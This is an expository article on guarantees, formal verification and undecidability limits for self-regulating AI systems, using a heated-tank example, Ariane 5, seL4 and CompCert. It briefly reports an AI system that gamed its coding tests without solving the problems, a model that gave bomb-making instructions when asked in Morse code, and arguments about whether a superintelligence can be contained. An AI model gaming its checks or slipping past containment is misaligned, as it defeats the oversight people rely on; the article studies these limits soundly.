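# Foolproof computing and programmed guarantees for self-regulating AI systems

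## What it means to guarantee a computer system's behaviour

Foolproof computing is the attempt to build computer systems that cannot go wrong. No engineer can promise that unconditionally, but engineers can sometimes give a guarantee, which is a statement that a specific system has a specific property, either always or with a stated probability, whenever stated assumptions hold. The property comes from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The strongest support for a guarantee is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets the specification in every case the model covers.

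The behaviour of AI systems is harder to guarantee than that of older software for two reasons. First, AI systems contain learned components, whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training on data rather than on rules written by a programmer. Second, some are self-regulating, meaning that they measure their own state or results and change their actions, their settings or even their own program in response. Whether a guarantee still holds after such changes depends on exactly what it promises, which the word "foolproof" does not make clear.

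### Three senses of "foolproof"

Merriam-Webster defines *foolproof* as so simple or reliable that it leaves "no opportunity for error, misuse, or failure". Dictionary.com adds a stronger sense, "involving no risk or harm, even when tampered with". These definitions include at least three separate requirements: that a system always does what its specification requires, that a careless or hostile user cannot make it go wrong, and that it causes no harm, whatever happens inside it.

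Engineers distinguish between reliability, safety and protection against misuse. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Protection against misuse falls partly under integrity, which the paper defines as the absence of improper alterations to the system.

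A system can have one of these qualities and lack another. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The onboard software took those signals for touchdown, as its engineers had been told it should, and shut the engines down too early. The spacecraft crashed, although the legs and the software had both performed correctly. Conversely, a heater that keeps going dead is unreliable, but it will not scald anyone. Dulac and colleagues call an operator who breaks a written procedure to prevent an accident "unreliable but safe".

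### The form of a guarantee

Whichever of these qualities is at stake, a guarantee has the same form:

*If assumptions A hold, system S has property P, always or with probability at least 1 − δ.*

Here δ (delta) is the chance of failure that the guarantee leaves open. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) write that formal verification provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", while other research programmes aim for systems that can be guaranteed to meet their specification with some probability. Older engineering practice is similar. Avižienis and colleagues require a dependability specification to give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for particular classes of faults and a particular environment of use. The fault classes and the environment are part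 of A, and the frequency is a δ.

A value of δ means little without a unit, such as "per day". If a system stays within its limits with probability 0.999 per day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent.

A heated tank can serve as the example. The liquid in it must never exceed 90 °C. If T is the temperature now and T′ the temperature one time step later, then

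T′ = T − 2 + 5u + d.

In each step the tank loses 2 °C to its surroundings. The heater adds up to 5 °C, depending on its power u, which a learned controller sets between 0 and 1. The last term, d, is a disturbance of at most 1 °C either way, from a draught or a warm inflow, for example. The controller receives a sensor reading of T that is within 0.5 °C of the true value.

In the guarantee that the tank's owner wants, S is the controller together with the sensor, the heater and the tank, and P is the condition that T stays at or below 90 °C at every step. A is the assumption that the equation describes the tank correctly, the disturbance and the sensor error stay within their bounds, the heater delivers the power that the controller sets, and the liquid starts at or below 90 °C. At full power, with the worst disturbance, the temperature can rise by 4 °C in one step, and with the heater off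 it falls by at least 1 °C. These figures give a safety limit on heater power, which holds only as long as A is true.

### How a guarantee fails

The specification may be wrong. Suppose the tank's engineers had written P as "the sensor reading never exceeds 90". A controller could satisfy that while the liquid stood at 90.5 °C. The Mars Polar Lander had a failure of this kind, and Dulac and colleagues trace most software-related accidents to errors in the requirements, where the software did exactly what its programmers intended. Learned components are especially prone to this problem because training pushes them towards meeting the literal specification. Song and colleagues describe an AI system that exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, producing solutions that passed the tests without solving the underlying problems. They distinguish validation, in which engineers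 check whether they built the right system, from verification, in which they check whether they built the system right. A system can pass verification because it meets its specification and still fail validation because the specification is wrong.

The system may also fail to meet a good specification, which is the ordinary kind of bug. If the tank's controller sets full power at a reading of 88 °C, the liquid may actually be at 88.5 °C and may reach 92.5 °C one step later. Such a defect may appear only in cases that nobody thinks to check. Song and colleagues mention an AI system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after the system's release.

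Finally, an assumption may be false. If a hot inflow raises the tank's disturbance to 3 °C, the liquid warms by 1 °C per step even with the heater off, so no controller, however well verified, can keep it below the limit by adjusting the heater.

The best-documented case of a false assumption is probably the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) records that the launcher veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the causes to the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Engineers had found seven variables that could produce an error when converted from one number format to another. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's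 workload under a target of 80 per cent, reasoning that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The reasoning was wrong for the variable called horizontal bias, because Ariane 5 picks up much more horizontal speed early in its flight than Ariane 4 did, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed.

That alone need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and that a backup unit can take over. The backup ran the same software and stopped as well. Lions writes that the decision to shut down the processor finally proved fatal. Both a false assumption about the trajectory and a specification that was wrong about errors contributed to the failure, and the two causes are hard to separate. Dulac and colleagues argue more generally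 that a component may be perfectly safe in one system and unsafe in another.

Ariane's engineers had no mathematical proof to rely on, but a system with proven parts can fail in the same way. WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, has two core parts: an exchange in which a device and an access point agree on a key, and the encryption that uses the key. Researchers had proved each part secure, but nobody had proved anything about the two working together. In 2017 an attack broke the combination. By replaying one message of the exchange, an attacker could make a device install the same key again, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat if the encryption is to be secure.

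### Degrees of self-regulation

So far S has stood still. Self-regulating systems differ in how much of S can move.

A controller with a fixed feedback rule changes its actions in response to the system, but never changes the rule itself. For example, a thermostat might always cut the power to a tank when the temperature reading passes 85 °C. This is the classical case of control, which Song and colleagues describe as managing a system towards a desired outcome despite disturbances, often in a feedback loop.

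A system that retunes or relearns keeps the same program but changes the numbers inside it. The tank's controller might adjust its settings every night based on the day's readings. The procedure for making these adjustments stays the same, but the controller may respond to a reading of 88 differently on Tuesday than it did on Monday.

A system that rewrites its own program can change anything it has access to, which may include the procedure it uses to make changes and the code that checks them.

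A guarantee must cover more when a system can change more of its own behaviour. The thermostat's guarantee must cover one rule. The relearning controller's guarantee must cover every setting that the nightly adjustment could reach, or someone must establish it again each morning. The self-rewriting system's guarantee must cover every program the system might write, and no checking program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the guarantee holds.

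Avižienis and colleagues, writing about conventional systems, count every modification during use as maintenance, and they treat maintenance as a development process, subject to the same faults as the original development. On this view, a nightly update is a small development project. Self-rewriting systems fit the scheme less neatly, because maintenance as they define it involves an external agent, such as a repairer, and a system that rewrites itself has none. But the same danger applies, because a program that writes code can introduce a fault just as a programmer can.

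### Proof and testing

Either a proof or a test can support the claim that S has P. For example, we can prove that the tank cools whenever the heater is off. With u = 0 the equation becomes T′ = T − 2 + d, and since d is at most 1, T′ is at most T − 1. This proof covers every temperature and every permitted disturbance, of which there are infinitely many, while a test covers one starting temperature and one sequence of disturbances.

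The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs in a program but can never show that it has none. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972), he called a convincing proof of correctness the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly. He added that programmers should let the proof and the program grow together (reproduced in the University of Texas at Austin's *Unit 3.1 Words of wisdom*).

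Dijkstra's remark about testing is too strong as it stands, and he qualified it in the same text. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that he accepted trying every input as a proof when a function has finitely many possible inputs. If the tank's sensor can produce 1,024 different readings and the controller responds only to the latest one, 1,024 tests are enough to establish how the controller behaves. But if the controller responds to the last ten readings, there are 1,024¹⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰, which makes exhaustive testing impractical.

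Tests do have one advantage over the proof above, which is about an equation. A trial run involves the actual tank, so it can expose a false assumption that the proof takes for granted. Lions concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory would have revealed the fault, but nobody ran one.

When exhaustive testing is impossible, statistics can still extract something from a clean record. Suppose a system fails each test with an unknown probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

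n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

After n tests without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. This bound uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests (2,995 without the approximation). A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The 95 per cent means that if the failure rate were as high as 3/n, the tests would show no failures no more than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the failure rate lies below the bound. A test-based guarantee therefore allows some rate of failure, and there is also a chance that a lucky run of tests has misled the testers.

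The number of tests needed also rises quickly. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, which would last about 342,000 years if each took an hour and they ran one after another. This is largely why proof is attractive for very demanding requirements. But proof is not yet an alternative for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither formal verification nor related quantitative methods could support strong assurances about how such systems behave.

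The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are independent and the test cases come up as they would in real use. 3,000 runs from the same starting temperature in the same weather provide little more evidence than one run. Ariane 5's software had worked well on Ariane 4, and engineers had simulated complete Ariane 5 flights many times, but the earlier flights followed a different trajectory and the simulations used a stand-in for the unit that failed. Random tests are also a poor guide to how an AI system open to the public will behave, because an attacker does not choose requests at random and will repeat one that works. Song and colleagues accept that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour.

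The system must also stay the same throughout testing and the period of use that follows. A controller that relearns every night breaks this condition with each update. If its operators can fit 500 test runs between updates, the best bound they can reach for the current version is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent per run. Years of earlier tests without a failure do not improve that bound unless there is a further argument that the old results still apply.

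## What no checking program can decide

A controller that retrains every night needs a new safety guarantee by morning, and testing is usually too slow to provide one. Ideally, a checking program would read the new controller's code, always finish, and correctly output "safe" or "unsafe". No program can do this for every controller that anyone could write. Some researchers have concluded from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI, which is a broader claim than the mathematics supports.

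### The halting problem

The limit comes from a simpler question, which is whether a program will ever stop. Some programs finish, while others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen, given the text of any program and its input. The British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that his original version concerned whether a machine would ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent question.

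The proof is short. Suppose a program H solves the halting problem. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p as its input and works as follows:

- Run H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
- If H outputs "halts", loop forever.
- If H outputs "runs forever", stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

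Running a program for long enough will confirm that it halts, if it does, but can't confirm that it runs forever, because a program that has not halted after a million steps might still halt on the next one. Some programs obviously run forever, such as one whose only instruction is to repeat itself, but no method can confirm this for every program that runs forever.

Safety rules are one-sided in the same way. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide which programs written by an AI assistant may run. If the rule forbids an action, the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens, but no finite record of good behaviour confirms compliance. A rule that the program must eventually answer every request is harder to check, because in general the gatekeeper can confirm neither compliance nor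 violation. A late answer may still arrive, and an answer today is no evidence that the next request will get one.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property, if the property meets two conditions. The property must depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning whether the program stops on each input and what output it gives. It must also be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it.

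The first condition excludes questions about how a program is built. Fox (2024) notes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that it is easy to decide whether a machine has exactly n internal states, even though some machines do and others do not.

The proof shows that a decider for any such property would also solve the halting problem.

1. Let Q be the property and R a program that supposedly decides it. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and suppose that it lacks Q. (If it has Q, use "not Q" instead, which R can decide just as well with its answers swapped.)
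2. Since Q is non-trivial, some program G has it.
3. Take any program M and any input i. Write a new program B that, on input x, first runs M on i, discards the result, and then runs G on x.
4. If M halts on i, B gives the same outputs as G and therefore has Q. If M never halts on i, B never reaches its second stage. It then behaves like the program that loops forever, so it lacks Q.
5. Apply R to the text of B. If R outputs that B has Q, M halts on i; otherwise M runs forever. R has solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

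Nobody has to run B for this to work. R only has to read it.

The same construction works for rules about what a program does while it runs, such as the limit on the heated tank. Suppose the heater stays off in any time step when it receives no command. A controller could run M on i one step at a time, sending no commands, and if M halts, command full power in every later step. At full power the liquid warms by at least 2 °C per step and eventually passes 90 °C, so this controller is safe exactly when M never halts on i.

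M can come from a real mathematical problem. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century, is that no such number exists. Certifying this program as safe would therefore mean proving the conjecture.

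### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a checking procedure that covers every program, always finishes and is never wrong. Dropping any one of these requirements makes checking possible.

The most useful requirement to give up is covering every program. Fox stresses that the theorem concerns deciding a property for all programs and does not prevent deciding it for a particular one. For example, if a thermostat program cuts the power whenever the reading passes 85 °C, a few lines of arithmetic prove that it keeps the tank below 90 °C. Programmers can also restrict themselves to a language in which proofs are easier. If every loop must have a maximum number of repetitions, fixed before it starts, every program halts and the halting problem does not arise. However, some computations cannot be written in such a language.

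A checker can also cover every program if it is allowed to output "unknown". For example, a checker for tank controllers might look only for a final line that every heater command passes through and that sets the power to zero when the reading is above 85 °C. It outputs "safe" if it finds this line and "unknown" otherwise. This checker always finishes and never certifies an unsafe controller, however complicated the rest of the code is, but it also fails to certify many safe controllers that achieve the same result differently. Compilers routinely make the same trade when they reject a program for mixing text and numbers in a line that would never have run.

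Better checkers leave fewer programs undecided, but none can decide every program. Pérez-Acle proves that any set of rules n bits long that never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify some safe program about n bits long. Adding AI to the checker does not remove this limit. Kang and Kim analyse a system in which a statistical model proposes candidates, such as inputs that might break a program, and a deterministic checker tests each one. If the checker confirms that an input breaks the program, the program is certainly unsafe. But if the system must give up after a computable number of attempts and report that no such input exists, it will be wrong about infinitely many programs, however good the model is. A better model finds more faults in the same number of attempts, but failing to find one does not prove that the program is safe.

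### Finite computers

These proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. If it receives no outside input, each state determines the next. Within 2^M steps it must therefore either stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it repeats the same cycle forever. A checker could decide whether it halts by simulating it for 2^M steps.

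This is rarely practical. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which gives 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. A machine that simulated 10^18 steps per second would need about 10^2448 seconds to run through them all. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a feasible number of states, which would take the same machine about two weeks. The main obstacle for a single run is time rather than memory, because the checker needs only a copy of the smaller computer's memory and a counter of about the same length. Melo and colleagues also say that checking any computer this way requires a much bigger one.

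A time limit on the program does not help much either. If a program may run for at most T steps, a checker can run it and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always correct can be much faster than this in the worst case. If a checker finished well before step T, a program could run the checker on the program's own text and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

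These figures all apply to the hardest cases or to checking by brute force. A proof can exist even when a system has a huge number of states, as the one-line proof about the cooling tank shows.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies Turing's result to AI. It defines a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program, R, with the state of the world, D, as input, and acts on the world according to the output. R must also be able to simulate any other program. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise.

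"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" concludes that containment is incomputable. Its proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program on an arbitrary input and then does something harmful. HaltHarm is harmful exactly when the program it runs halts, so a procedure that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

The result about predicting harm is correct, but the conclusion about containment depends heavily on the requirement to allow every harmless action. A strategy that blocked every action it could not prove harmless would contain the machine in the ordinary sense. It would fail the paper's definition only because it would also block some harmless actions. A machine that can simulate any program is also still predictable in some respects. For example, a computer with no connection to the tank's heater will never turn it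 on, whatever program it runs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not accept such restrictions. This may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and the halting problem is no evidence for it. Their comparison with busy beavers, small machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, now supports the opposite view. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 machines with five working states would run forever, but could not prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished a computer-checked proof that settled the question for every five-state machine, although the general problem remains undecidable.

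Fox raises a different objection, that containment may depend on how a machine computes as well as on what it outputs. A machine might reveal a secret to anyone watching its memory by writing the secret there, even if it erased it before answering. Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on how a machine computes, so it leaves open whether containment is decidable, though Fox sees reasons to expect that it is not.

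### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the qualities in their title. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

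Their proof for general program properties adapts easily to the tank. Let A be an accurate checker that always finishes. Write a controller that first runs A on the controller's own text, which a program can obtain by a standard technique. If A outputs "safe", the controller sets full power permanently, and otherwise it leaves the heater off. A cannot output "safe", because that would make the answer false, so the heater stays off and the controller is safe. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that the controller is safe, but A can only answer "don't know", so by definition it does not have human-level reasoning.

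People succeed here because they have an extra premise, that A is accurate. If that premise is false, their proof fails. Panigrahy and Sharan show that giving A the missing answer produces a new checker, which the same construction defeats. They also extend the result to systems that output probabilities. If such a system always finishes and its probabilities are right to within 0.25, it must always abstain on some program that halts at least 99 per cent of the time.

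Under these definitions, a system falls short of human-level reasoning if it leaves a single problem unsolved. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. An engineer who wants a safe tank controller has no reason to write one that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite. Their definition of accuracy concerns the claims a system makes about problems, so the theorem does not show that a highly capable system must act dangerously.

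### Sound, complete and tractable

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that a procedure for verifying AI systems can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three, when alignment must hold over an open-ended set of inputs. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one never rejects an aligned system. A tractable procedure's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

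The first of Agarwal's two arguments is computational. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out a checking procedure that is sound, complete and certain to finish. She accepts that deployed language models are not strictly in this class, because their context windows are fixed and their precision is finite. For them she relies on the known hardness of checking neural networks, which rules out a tractable procedure under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

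Agarwal's second argument is statistical, and it is weaker than she claims. She considers a simple system that outputs 1 when its input x, between 0 and 1, is greater than a threshold θ, and counts it as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for every input outside the narrow gap between them. A verifier that tests only inputs outside this gap must treat both systems the same way, so it either certifies the bad one or rejects the good one. But her definition gives the verifier the system itself, including θ, so the verifier can compare θ with 0.05 directly. This check is sound, complete and tractable. The argument holds for testing from the outside, but not for proofs that use the system's internal structure.

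This objection does not refute the trilemma, because the first argument is enough to establish it. But the trilemma concerns a procedure for a whole class of systems. A designer who needs to certify only one system can give up completeness, accept that the checker will reject many good designs, and keep changing the design until it passes.

### Designing for proof

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They argue that designers should instead build systems from a finite set of components proved to have the desired property, and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

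The main example is whether a program halts. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always finishes, and so does any finite chain of such networks. That guarantee can disappear when a programmer puts the network inside a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps calling a language model until it decides its task is complete. Limiting the total number of steps restores the guarantee.

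Melo and colleagues go further, claiming that a system's other properties become decidable once it always halts. That is true only if its inputs also have a maximum size. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program, M, for n steps, and misbehave if M has stopped by then. The first program always halts, but it behaves well for every n only if M never halts. Deciding whether it is safe is therefore as hard as the halting problem. If input size is limited, there are finitely many cases, although there may be far too many to check one by one.

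Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness helps with checking only one system at a time. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can confirm every logical statement that holds in all finite structures. But he accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, which is all the designer needs, at least until the system starts to change itself.

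These impossibility results therefore do not undermine the case for designing systems so that they can be proved safe, but that approach is much less help with systems that already exist. Developers train large AI models to perform well, and nothing in that process makes a short proof of safety likely. The theorems rule out a general method that would always either find such a proof or show that the model is unsafe, though they do not show that any particular model lacks a proof. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the theoretical obstacle was "adversarial rather than typical". This is only weak evidence about trained models, which are very different from random programs. It is weaker still for AI agents that write and run new code, since their designers do not choose the programs that need checking.

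If a model wasn't designed to make proof possible, a checker that never gives a wrong answer will usually output "unknown". The model's operators can then refuse to use it, rely on weaker evidence, or build a provable part around it. Melo and colleagues suggest doing the last of these by passing every output through a judge function that replaces unacceptable outputs with a safe default. This works even if nobody understands the model, provided that the model always finishes and the judge function is correct. For the tank, the judge function needs only the temperature reading and the proposed heater power, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably predicts whether a page of advice will harm the reader.

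## How a program is proved correct

A judge function that blocks bad outputs helps only if its code is correct. The tank's judge function is short enough to prove correct by hand, and researchers have used the same method on an operating system kernel, a compiler and the code that encrypts Signal messages.

### Preconditions and postconditions

The tank's learned controller proposes a heater power u, and a piece of limiting code reduces it if necessary before it reaches the heater. When the sensor reading is m, the code allows a power of at most (90.5 − m)/5, which keeps the liquid at or below 90 °C one step later even with the worst permitted sensor error and disturbance. At a reading of 88 the limit is 0.5, or half power, and at 90 it is 0.1. The code has three lines:

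- Compute the limit, (90.5 − m)/5.
- If u is greater than the limit, set u to the limit.
- Otherwise, leave u as it is.

A correctness proof needs a precondition, which must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. For the limiting code they are:

Precondition: 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 and m ≤ 90.5

Postcondition: 0 ≤ u ≤ (90.5 − m)/5

A correctness proof shows that whenever the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds at the end. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare published this way of reasoning about programs in 1969.

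The code can take either of two branches, and each branch creates a proof obligation, a statement that someone must prove.

If u is greater than the limit, the code sets u to the limit, (90.5 − m)/5, so the new u does not exceed it. The new u is also at least 0, because m is at most 90.5.

If u is not greater than the limit, the code leaves it unchanged. The result is therefore within the limit, and it is at least 0 by the precondition.

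These few lines cover every reading and every proposed power that the precondition allows. A program with twenty such choices in a row has 2^20 possible routes, or about a million, which makes it impractical to prove each one separately. The programmer can instead state a condition that must hold between each choice and the next, which leaves forty short proofs.

The proof uses the condition m ≤ 90.5 only once, in the first branch, but fails without it. At m = 91 the limit is (90.5 − 91)/5 = −0.1, so the postcondition requires a power that is at least 0 and at most −0.1. No number meets both requirements, so rewriting the code can't fix this. The current code would set u to −0.1, and the heater's response would depend on its electronics.

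The reading never gets that high under the tank's assumptions, because the liquid is at most 90 °C and the sensor is off by at most 0.5 °C. But if the sensor drifts, a reading of 91 °C is possible, and the proof then guarantees nothing. The number conversion that failed on Ariane 5 had an unstated precondition of the same kind, that the number was small enough to fit the new format.

A cautious programmer would add a branch that switches the heater off when m is above 90.5. The code would then behave sensibly at every reading, but it would need a different postcondition, one that requires u to be 0 whenever m is above 90.5.

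### Loops

Loops are harder because the number of routes through them may have no limit. Suppose the tank has n sensors instead of one, and the code uses the highest of their readings as m:

- Set h to the first reading and k to 1.
- While k is less than n, add 1 to k. Then, if reading k is greater than h, set h to reading k.

The precondition is that n is at least 1, and the postcondition is that h is at least as high as all n readings. (A program that always set h to 1,000 would probably satisfy this too, so a full specification would add that h must equal one of the readings.)

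The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true when the loop begins and after every round. In this program, the invariant is that k is at most n and h is at least as high as each of the first k readings.

1. At the start, k is 1 and h is the first reading, so the invariant is true.
2. Suppose it is true before a round. The loop runs only if k is less than n, so adding 1 keeps k at or below n. If the next reading is greater than h, it becomes the new h, which is then higher than all the earlier readings. If it is not greater, h is already high enough. The invariant is true again in both cases.
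3. The loop ends when k is no longer less than n, which means that k equals n. The invariant is now the postcondition.

So far the proof shows only that the answer is right if the program finishes. A program that looped forever would meet this standard for any postcondition, so the proof must also show that the loop finishes. It does, because n − k falls by 1 in each round and can't go below 0.

Choosing the invariant is usually the difficult part. For example, "h is at least as high as reading k" also stays true after every round, but at the end it covers only the last reading. The limits on checking programs apply here too, so no automatic method can find and confirm a suitable invariant for every correct loop. But once someone supplies one, the statements left to prove contain no loops.

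### The proof checker

Anyone can check the proofs above by reading them. For longer proofs, researchers use a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a logic. The best-known systems that include one are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. If someone removed m ≤ 90.5 from the precondition of the limiting code, the checker would reject the proof at the step that claims 90.5 − m is not negative, because nothing would justify that step. The rejection would show that this proof was faulty, but the program might still be correct, and another proof might succeed.

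Turing's and Rice's results do not prevent this kind of checking, because the checker only follows a finite list of steps it is given. Software can also find the steps when the obligations involve only sums and comparisons, as those of the limiting code do. Harder obligations need a person or, increasingly, an AI model to find the steps.

A proof can be trusted even if its author is unreliable, as long as the checker has no bug that lets a false proof through. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for large language models. If a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

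The length of the proof doesn't matter either. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2026. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to read, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on it and announced "full confidence" in the result the next day.

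### seL4 and CompCert

The two classic verified systems date from before AI could help. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs use memory and devices. Its specification describes what each kernel operation should do, and its developers proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls it the first formally verified general-purpose operating system kernel.

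Kleppmann reports that in 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and that its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. He argues that for most software, such a proof would have cost more than the bugs.

A proof about C code doesn't cover the machine instructions that the processor runs. A compiler translates the code into those instructions, and a bug in the compiler can break a program that was correct as written. CompCert, a verified C compiler, closes most of this gap. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CompCert's first verified version consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years, spread over five years.

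CompCert's main theorem is that if the compiler successfully compiles a program, the resulting assembly code has only observable behaviours that the original program allowed. This holds only if the original program can't "go wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array, because C sets no requirements for what happens after that.

The compiler rewrites the program in a series of passes, each producing a slightly different form. For each pass, the developers defined what it means for a state of the old program to match a state of the new one, and proved that the states continue to match as the programs run. This applies the idea of a loop invariant to two programs at once. Combining the proofs for all the passes gives the theorem for the whole compiler.

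Unlike the other components, the register allocator, which assigns values to the processor's few fastest storage slots, has no correctness proof of its own. Instead, a small verified program checks each of its results. The tank's limiting code makes an unproved controller usable in much the same way.

CompCert's theorem covers only successful compilations, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. People know that CompCert is useful because they have run it.

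Testing also provides independent evidence that CompCert's proof was worth the effort. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. When the results differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover, and about six years of processor time turned up no wrong translations in the verified core. This is a striking result for the proof, although part of the difference may be that CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than its competitors and so has fewer chances to make mistakes.

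### The falling cost of proof

AI models have greatly reduced the time and money needed for proofs like these. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes an AI-assisted verification of part of the Move programming language that took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents produced about 5,100 theorems with 125,000 lines of proof, at an average cost of a few dollars per line of program code. Each line of seL4 required half a day of a specialist's time, which costs at least a hundred dollars or so. The comparison is rough because the programs are very different, but the drop is too large to be explained by the choice of programs.

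These figures leave out some of the work. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gives one of the lowest, 11.4 hours and $466.99 for the full verification of production cryptographic code. But the AI system was given a description of what the library's main functions had to do and a collection of mathematical facts it could assume were true. The price covers the rest of the proof, including the specifications of the library's internal functions.

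In Wang and colleagues' project, one expert directed a group of AI agents that translated CompCert's verified core from Rocq into Lean in about six weeks. The original was by then about 149,000 lines long, and the agents had to complete 4,908 separate proofs. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction. The six weeks can't be compared directly with the three person-years for CompCert's first version, because the agents already had the right definitions and theorems to copy and knew that proofs existed.

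### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the method to software that wasn't designed for it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications stating that no input can cause a crash, including inputs the tests never tried.

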